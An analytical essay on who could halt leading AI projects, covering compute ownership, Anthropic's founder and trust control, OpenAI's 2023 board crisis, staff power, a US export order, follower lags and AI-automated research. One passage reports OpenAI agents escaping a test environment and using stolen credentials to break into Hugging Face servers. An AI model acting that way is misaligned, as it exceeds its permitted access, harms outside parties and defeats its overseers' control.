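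But most of the people who control these chips are not the people Harris complains about. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. By this measure, Altman and Amodei control almost none of the chips, while Oracle, which has no famous AI model, is one of the five giants.

Owning chips also differs from using them to build leading models. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but rents much of it to other companies and uses some to choose advertisements. Meta needs a lot of its chips to decide what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what five leading developers actually used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their products:

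| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

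The middle estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. In its main scenario, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total running at the time at the equivalent of 16 million H100s, which would give the five developers 38%. If new chips took six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million would have been running, and the share would be 51%. Epoch concludes that the five probably used less than half.

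A cloud company could still badly hurt a developer that depends on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that a single Amazon site in Indiana held the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably its only major user. The site made up about 40% of Anthropic's compute at the time. If Amazon switched it off, Anthropic could not quickly find as many chips elsewhere, especially in a year when rental prices have risen by about 30%.

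A leading project could probably still find chips to rent, though. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and part of its successor, from Musk's xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If a direct competitor will rent chips to Anthropic, it is hard to imagine every cloud company refusing.

The owners also have large investments in their customers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the price set for its stock market listing in November. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A cloud company that cut Anthropic off for safety reasons would lose a huge customer and much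 of the value of its investment.

Even all five owners together might not be able to stop everyone. They hold 71% of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, which leaves nearly 6 million with other owners, more than three times what OpenAI used. These chips are scattered among many companies, some of them Chinese, so nobody could quickly combine them into one project, but a determined developer could still turn to those companies.

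The spare chips may not last, since OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power. If theirs keeps growing about fourfold a year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Developers who used that much would be easier to find and inspect, but the companies that rent them computing power would depend on them even more.

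Türk is therefore right that ownership is very concentrated and that there are no common rules for the pace of AI development. But the owners' power to stop a project is mostly theoretical, because stopping one would cost them a great deal of money and their competitors would gladly take the customer.

### Founders with most of the votes

Anthropic's founders arranged to keep control of the company before they sold shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the October 2026 filing, which creates five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9% of the vote, however many exist.

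The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. It gives them the deciding vote on almost all shareholder decisions, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's vote splits in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose the share if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

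The main exception is the board. Another single share, Class T, lets Anthropic's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors. In October, the trust had one empty seat and four members, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it can remove the directors it chose and elect others.

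There are two ways to halt Anthropic from the top. Amodei could order it, presumably with the other founders' support. Or the trustees could install four directors who wanted to stop, and those directors could outvote the other three and replace Amodei if he refused. Ordinary shareholders could do neither, and they could not easily punish a decision to stop, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh its stated mission against profit. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that mission.

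On paper, this is a serious power to stop a project, and it is shared more widely than at some competitors. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, contrasts Anthropic's seven founders with SpaceX, whose stock market listing in June left power concentrated in Musk. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone has long held a majority of the votes. For years the company resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

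Concentrated control of a company can make its AI project easier or harder to stop. If Musk or Zuckerberg decided that AI was too dangerous, he could close his company's project and no shareholder could remove him for it. An ordinary chief executive who did the same might be fired within a week. But if Musk or Zuckerberg is determined to go ahead, hardly anyone inside the company can stop him.

Amodei has promised to use his power if he has to. On the day of the listing, he wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic could probably afford a pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing then raised about $80 billion more. Against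 that, $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. It could also keep selling its existing models while training no new ones. But after a year or two, customers would start moving to better models from other companies, and Anthropic would still be paying for unused chips.

Two months earlier, Amodei had published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down but did not announce that Anthropic would stop by itself, presumably because he doubts this would give the world the extra time.

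### What happened when a board used its power

OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it could not keep him out. The directors were unusually free to dismiss him because they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped to design this structure so that investors could not push the company into recklessness. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how, after the dismissal, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff campaigned for his return, which took five days.

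The staff played a decisive part in this. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft also had the chips they would need to continue their work. If they had left, the directors could have kept their legal authority over OpenAI, but the company might have had almost no employees.

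Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when Altman came back. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, both spoke about the decision to dismiss Altman, AP reported. Musk argued that the board had detected deceptive conduct by Altman, but the verdict did not settle that question.

The directors may have failed partly because they surprised staff and investors with the decision and told the public little more than that they had lost confidence in Altman. A board that temporarily halted one training run and explained a specific danger might get far more support.

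Still, other companies face the same pressures. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that Thanksgiving assuring clients and investors that nothing similar could happen at his company. The trust gives Anthropic's directors some protection, since investors can't vote out its trustees. But the trustees can't stop employees from leaving. Anthropic's employees own shares that would fall in value if the company stopped, and Amazon or Google could offer them jobs and chips, as Microsoft did in 2023.

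### Staff who can leave

If employees could bring back a chief executive, perhaps they could also stop a dangerous project. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for over a decade, argues that researchers have more power than the executives on magazine covers. The investor, like the entrepreneur Naveen Rao, thinks very few people can build the best models. Standout researchers earn $5 million or more a year, and losing many of them could be fatal to a company.

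Employees have used this power in smaller ways, by objecting to military contracts, asking regulators to investigate their own employer and demanding protection for whistleblowers. The essay suggests that they could go further by organising, for example to elect a representative to the company's board or to insist that executives consult them before important decisions.

According to the essay, a company's leaders control the money for training, and there may be no single employee who could block a release. Some people have resigned because they could not change their company's direction, but others take their place, "often with similar ideas". Some, like Anthropic's founders, left to start competitors.

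In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The firings show how exposed a small group can be. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak says he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can still check what they are doing. According to the letter the three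 published, he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI says its firing of three safety researchers had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders say the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter describes. The leaders also say that they are completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and that they agree with the letter that the whole industry should keep its models monitorable.

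Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details of its investigation. It may have had good reason to act, since a company that guards dangerous technology can't let employees decide which secrets to share. But whatever OpenAI's motives, the dismissals may still discourage others, as the researchers fear. Employees who see three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside evaluators may well become more cautious about talking to evaluators.

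The three researchers were also much easier to do without than the 700 people who signed the letter in 2023. The signers wanted the company to carry on under the same leader, and most stood to gain financially if it did. Employees who wanted to stop a project would be asking one another to give up that money. They might do it if the danger looked obvious enough, but no leading AI company has yet faced a strike aimed at stopping a project. If AI systems take over most of the research, as Davidson expects, threatening to leave will also give employees much less power.

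### An order with 90 minutes' notice

A government can stop a leading project without the agreement of anyone at the company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The department reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the fullest account.

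The order began with a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The warning had more effect in a few hours than Anthropic's shareholders could have had in a year, and Amazon didn't have to switch off any chips.

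Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate. In late June the Commerce Department let some trusted American companies and government agencies use Mythos again. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

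The speed is impressive, but the order covered only access to two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones, and the company released stronger versions of both in November. Keeping foreign employees away from the best models may have slowed some research for a couple of weeks. To halt training, officials would need to know what Anthropic was training and keep checking that it had stopped.

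The law is also uncertain. Export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border, and Reddie points out that nobody has settled what counts as an export when a model stays on American computers and people abroad send it questions. The Atlantic Council's article calls export controls a poor fit. Under its proposal, Congress would require written evidence of broad, ongoing harm before the government could suspend a public model, and emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders but make it harder to sustain a long halt if a danger were serious but difficult to prove.

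The administration has since relied more on voluntary agreements with companies. An executive order from early June had already asked agencies to design a framework under which developers would share their most advanced models with the government before release. Mondaq's *License To Model* puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because companies join under the threat of export controls, and it mentions reports that the government was also intervening in OpenAI's releases. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the framework was still not public by mid-October and describes it as a de facto licensing system. If that description is right, the US government can now delay a leading American model under rules the public can't see.

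A second agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed on 29 September. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind.) Companies signed it with President Trump, and its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Unlike the June order, the accord covers several leading projects at once. But because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor who finds a serious problem can't make a company stop. After the June order, the companies might reasonably suspect that the government would make them stop instead.

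### One project or all of them

Several people or institutions could each stop one leading project, at least for a while. The US government could probably do it within hours if it were willing to stretch the law. Musk or Zuckerberg could shut down his own project. Anthropic's founders or trustees could halt Anthropic if enough of the staff went along, and a large cloud company could cripple a project that runs on its servers.

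None of them could stop the other projects in the same way. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June order was hard to sustain because comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. Customers who lost Fable for 19 days could use another company's model. The effect of a longer halt at Anthropic is harder to predict, because it would depend on how soon competitors could match what Anthropic had been about to build.

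Stopping every project is much harder than stopping any one, even if each company is fairly willing. Suppose there are six leading companies and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to stop. The chance that all six agree is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each has a 50% chance, it is less than 2%. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because each company's choice depends on what it sees the others doing. A rule that bound all six would therefore be more likely to work than asking each company separately to stop voluntarily.

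The concentration of chips that alarms Türk would make such a rule easier to enforce. The five largest owners, which hold 71% of the world's AI compute, are all American, so the US government alone could make them halt training runs that broke a limit, as Lovely suggests.

An American rule would not cover Chinese developers, who are not far behind and have their own chips, and it could not recall models that people have already downloaded. Only the Chinese government could readily halt the Chinese projects. Together, the two governments could probably stop every leading project today, far more than any chief executive, board or cloud company could stop.

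## Whether the leaders could be replaced

If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the effect on when powerful AI arrives would depend on the companies that carried on. Suppose four projects, A, B, C and D, would finish building it at months 0, 3, 7 and 30, where month 0 is the date when A would succeed. The delay is the time from month 0 until the first of the remaining projects finishes:

| Who stops | Who finishes first | Delay |
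|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 months |
| B | A | None |
| A and B | C | 7 months |
| B, C and D | A | None |
| A, B and C | D | 30 months |
| All four | Nobody | Until a new project succeeds |

The head of C can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because A and B would both finish first. But if A and B have already agreed to stop, C decides whether powerful AI comes at month 7 or month 30, a difference of 23 months.

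The gaps between the projects matter more than the number of projects. If D would finish at month 8 instead of month 30, persuading the same three companies to stop would gain only eight months.

### What happens to the others when a leader stops

The table assumes that each project's date doesn't depend on what the others do. But stopping A might slow B down, because followers learn from leaders, or speed it up, because A's staff, investors and customers might move to B.

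Suppose A is 24 months from finishing and B is three months behind, so B has 27 months of work left at its present speed. Leave out C and D for simplicity. If B works at s times its present speed once A has stopped, the delay in months is:

27/s − 24

If B's speed doesn't change, s is 1 and the delay is three months, as in the table. If B works 20% more slowly without A to learn from, the delay is almost ten months. If B hires A's researchers, rents A's chips and works 20% faster, it finishes six weeks before A would have, so stopping A makes powerful AI arrive sooner. A modest change in speed can outweigh A's original lead because it affects all 27 months of B's remaining work.

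Nobody knows what s would be, because no leading project has stopped for long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the rest of its research continued, so the pause is weak evidence of what rivals would do if OpenAI closed.

Staff and money can create a new leader quickly. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared the largest training runs that companies had announced. Google's laboratories led for much of the 2010s, and then OpenAI overtook them with Microsoft's help. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, with many former OpenAI employees. By 2023 it had trained Claude 2, which Cottier and colleagues estimated was the third-largest run up to that time. Experienced people with enough money therefore needed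 about two years to get from nothing to near the front, though they might have taken longer if the older companies had not still been publishing some of their research.

Customers can switch companies faster than staff can. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, use of models from the top American laboratories rose by two-thirds from May to June 2026, while use of those from the top Chinese laboratories tripled. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes some of the growing interest in Chinese models to Washington's unpredictable limits on access to the best American ones. The Chinese models are also much cheaper, so the June order against Anthropic can't be the only cause of the change. Still, a company that stopped selling its models would probably lose many customers to competitors within weeks, and their money would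 help pay for the competitors' next training runs.

Researchers seem unlikely to move from America to China in large numbers. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks any brain drain during a slowdown would be too small to matter. This is convincing if one American company stops, because its staff could join another, but less so if all of them stop, since the figures come from years when American companies were hiring as many good researchers as they could find.

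### How far behind the followers are

The best-measured gap is between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind since January.

To get this figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent earlier date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because a model could count as having caught up even if its score was slightly lower. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. An earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

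There are two reasons to think the true gap is larger. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that they lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Second, closed companies don't always release their best models.

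*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, comparing models on a single index. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

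It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and had fallen to 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. The two analyses use different tests, and one good release can change the result within a month. DeepSeek estimated in April 2026 that its new V4 model was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

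None of these figures measures the delay if one company stopped. If Anthropic alone stopped, the delay might well be shorter than the open-weight lag, because the nearest replacement is another closed company. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. The open-weight lag is more relevant if all the leading American companies stopped and Chinese developers carried on.

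Amodei makes a calculation of this kind in "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large it would have to be before America could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that the fear of losing to China would persist with almost any lead.

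Amodei's calculation also treats the Chinese projects' speed as fixed. If they are only four months behind partly because they learn from American companies, they would slow down when those companies did. The American companies could then pause for more than four months before anyone overtook them.

### Competing with a tenth of the chips

Whether the followers could progress as fast without a leader depends on how they keep up now. They have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a company with a tenth of the compute might compete: having better ideas, copying the leaders' ideas, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

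Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company more. If both companies find a way to halve the compute they need, one still has ten times as much as the other.

A shortage of compute can lead to good ideas. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. Companies with few chips have a strong reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of compute, whereas a leader may not want to risk a very large training run on one. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Some ideas, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger runs, so the richest companies benefit most. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect poorer companies to innovate faster, and thinks the opposite is more likely.

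The record up to 2023 fits this view. Cottier and colleagues traced the techniques behind the ten largest well-documented language models and found that Google's were the most widely used, followed by OpenAI's. But OpenAI was short of chips until Microsoft helped it get more. So a company with little money can replace a rich one if someone gives it enough funding.

Copying can be quick. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible can persuade competitors to put serious effort into it. This is one reason why cases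 where several groups make the same discovery are a poor guide to how soon a follower would have acted without the leader's example.

Even so, a copier has to work out which details matter and then train a new model, which might take three months while the leader makes further progress. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't spare them most of the research. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

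Training on a rival's outputs, or distillation, seems to help the most, though how closely the student model matches its teacher can vary by subject. Epoch AI reports that a 7-billion-parameter model taught by DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, close to the teacher's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on difficult science questions, compared with the teacher's 71.5%.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match a broad range of abilities with roughly several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to two and a half. That would explain how followers stay within months of the leaders without overtaking them. It also agrees with the MIT study of 809 models, in which compute explained most of the performance at the frontier. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a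 follower overtaking the leaders, particularly if someone makes another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

Copying and distillation both depend on someone else being ahead. If all the leaders stopped, the followers would have to rely much more on their own ideas and experiments, for which they have the least compute. They would probably still reach the leaders' present level on schedule, since they could keep learning from existing models for as long as those stayed on sale, but getting beyond that level would take longer. The measured lag of a few months therefore probably underestimates the delay if every company with a lot of compute stopped.

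Chinese developers may already be learning how much they depend on others. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because the United States had made it harder to rent advanced chips in Asia. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from reduced access to chips and how much from the greater difficulty of distillation.

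If a leading company stopped, others could also use its chips. For example, the cloud companies that own the chips Anthropic uses could rent them to somebody else. An American company with good researchers and too little compute might then take Anthropic's place, just as OpenAI once caught up with Google. American export rules would make it harder for Chinese companies to get those chips.

### What a researcher's pay shows

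Some researchers may be harder to replace than any company. The best-paid researchers at leading companies earn perhaps $30 million a year or more, over ten times as much as most of their colleagues. If pay reflected ability, losing one of them would be like losing ten ordinary researchers.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) uses what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect to explain why pay could differ this much even if ability hardly did. The effect arises only if one person's work reaches a very large market and several slightly worse people can't do the job of one better person.

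At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres by 0.12 seconds and got far more attention and money than the runner-up. Billions of people could watch the same race, and two slower runners could not replace one fast one. Without Bolt, the winner would have finished only 0.12 seconds later. His rewards reflect how much it mattered to be first, and they are very little evidence of how long the world would have waited for someone else to finish.

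AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT runs on a handful of models and has nearly a billion users, so a small improvement reaches all of them at once. If a company expects $100 billion in sales, and one researcher's choices would raise that by 0.1% more than the next-best candidate's, the company could pay that researcher up to $100 million extra and still break even. Meta allegedly offered OpenAI researchers pay packages of about that size.

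Extra researchers can't easily make up for the lack of a superstar because they have to share the same chips. In an example from Epoch AI, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring a second very good researcher may not help much, since both might get the same two insights.

The example also shows that a small edge can matter to the pace of research. If researchers had two insights in the time they would otherwise have had three, and nothing else limited progress, two years of work would take three. But nobody knows whether the real difference is that large, and pay doesn't measure it, because a company might pay ten times as much for either a 2% or a 50% advantage if the prize were big enough. Existing tests of research skill use small, isolated tasks, so they are a poor guide to who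 can direct a project with millions of lines of code.

Companies pay senior researchers partly for things other than ability. A researcher may manage a large team, or know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. That knowledge is worth a lot to a rival, but the researcher's old colleagues still have it after the researcher leaves. A company may therefore offer a fortune to someone whose departure would hardly slow their old employer. If that person retired instead, AI development might be delayed very little.

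Rao put the number of researchers who matter at a couple of hundred, and others guess 100. These informal guesses depend heavily on their assumptions. If the big American developers employ 25,000 people and the top 1% do most of the important work, 250 people matter. The number falls to 25 if the top 0.1% do most of it, and rises to 2,500 if the top 10% do. Nobody has good evidence for any of these percentages.

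Past departures suggest that companies can replace quite large groups. OpenAI lost many employees to Anthropic around 2021 and still trained GPT-4, then the largest known model. It might have done so sooner if they had stayed, but it didn't need them. DeepSeek, which by Qian's account had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, has stayed within months of the frontier. So a fairly small team can follow the leaders closely, though it may not be able to lead.

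Replacing everyone at once would be much harder. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a gathering of researchers, which Heath attended, where people worried that too much talent was collecting inside a few closed companies. If they are right, universities and smaller firms have fewer experienced people who could take over. Thousands of others could learn, as Altman believes, but they would need time and probably teachers.

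A resignation can also matter because of what the person says. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure helped increase public anxiety about AI. Within days, Amodei, Altman and other leaders called for a slower pace, though they may have had other reasons. Anthropic could hire someone else to do Coxon's work, but that wouldn't undo the effect of his warning.

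### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the work that these researchers used to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

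The agents are much better at some jobs than others. Their success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% on launching one, and 25% on writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

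Anthropic had published a different measure in September, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" at the level just below full autonomy, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

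Both companies sell these agents and have a reason to make them look useful. But both also reported clear limits, and their figures broadly agree. In August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for every eight hours of human work, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people gave the agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

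OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If that answer is accurate, six people with agents are worth about as much to them as ten without. That would make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is a large gain but far from enough to run a laboratory without staff.

People still come up with most of the good ideas in AI research. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said the main idea came from a person but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae also reports that some researchers think AI agents lack judgement about what is worth trying, while another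 has "no confidence" that people will keep their advantage for long.

For now, automation makes most researchers easier to replace but may make a few harder to replace. An agent can already do most of the job of an engineer who monitors training runs. Someone with unusually good judgement can direct many agents instead of a few colleagues, so their choices affect more of the research. Epoch AI expects the pay of such people to rise further. If AI systems become better than people at choosing experiments, this advantage will disappear.

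Automation would also let fewer people carry out a project. Suppose a project that needs 1,000 researchers today could manage with 50 people and a large number of agents. Each of the 50 would be easier to replace than a researcher is now, because the agents would do most of the work and could explain it to a newcomer. The project's leader would also need only 50 willing people, and could ignore objections from the other 950. A small group could therefore become sufficient to build powerful AI, while the project would depend less on any particular member.

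Whoever controls the chips would gain the most from this change, because agents need compute to run. Help Net Security notes that compute may become a more important limit on AI research as other obstacles disappear. A follower could make up for a shortage of experienced staff by running more agents, but only if it had plenty of chips.

Automation could make the leading companies harder to replace, even while it made their staff easier to replace. Epoch AI points out that leaders can use more copies of better models to speed up their own research. If a leader is four months ahead and its research becomes three times as fast while its follower's speed stays the same, the follower will be 16 months behind after six months. But if the follower's research also becomes three times as fast, it can do the four months of work separating them in about six weeks. The outcome will depend largely on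 whether followers can get agents nearly as good as the leader's and enough chips to run them.

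## How beliefs about control change the risk estimate

When one company replaces another as the leading AI developer, powerful AI may arrive at about the same time but under a different owner. That change matters little to someone who expects that nobody will be able to control the AI, but enormously to someone who expects it to do exactly what its owner wants.

Both dangers can go into one estimate. Suppose somebody has built powerful AI. There is a chance m that it is misaligned, and a chance d that misalignment ends in catastrophe. Otherwise the AI obeys its holders, meaning the people who can decide what it does, and there is a chance h that at least one of them causes a catastrophe with it. The total chance of catastrophe is:

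P = m × d + (1 − m) × h

If n people or groups hold powerful AI, and each independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance h that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the unilateralist's curse.

### Five holders or a thousand

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and misalignment ends in catastrophe half the time. That contributes 10 percentage points to the total, however many holders there are. The rest depends on the holders:

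| Holders | Chance that each causes catastrophe | Risk from misalignment | Risk from holders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 7.7% | about 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 10% | 0.8% | about 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 50.6% | about 61% |

Going from five holders of powerful AI to a thousand can cut the total risk by more than a third or more than triple it, depending on how likely each holder is to cause a catastrophe. The total stays the same if each of the thousand is about 200 times less likely to cause one than each of the five. People who argue about whether to spread AI widely are often arguing about this ratio without mentioning it.

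Each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe depends on what they want and what they can do. Suppose 1% of the thousand holders would try to cause one. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each holder's chance is 0.001%, and the total is 11%. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each holder's chance is 0.1%, and the total is 61%. The holders are equally malicious in both cases, so the total rises only because their attacks are more likely to work.

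Whether an attack works depends partly on whether other people with powerful AI can stop it. If one person in a thousand tries to seize a government, the 999 others with equally good AI might notice and resist. If that person releases an engineered germ, the others may not be able to make and distribute a vaccine in time. Spreading powerful AI among a thousand people could therefore make coups less likely and engineered pandemics more likely.

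It can also be hard to say who counts as a holder. Vincent, Prewitt and Li point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) that open models may fail to spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from the open ones. If a million people download a model, there might be a million more possible hackers but no one new who could check the power of a president or a leading company.

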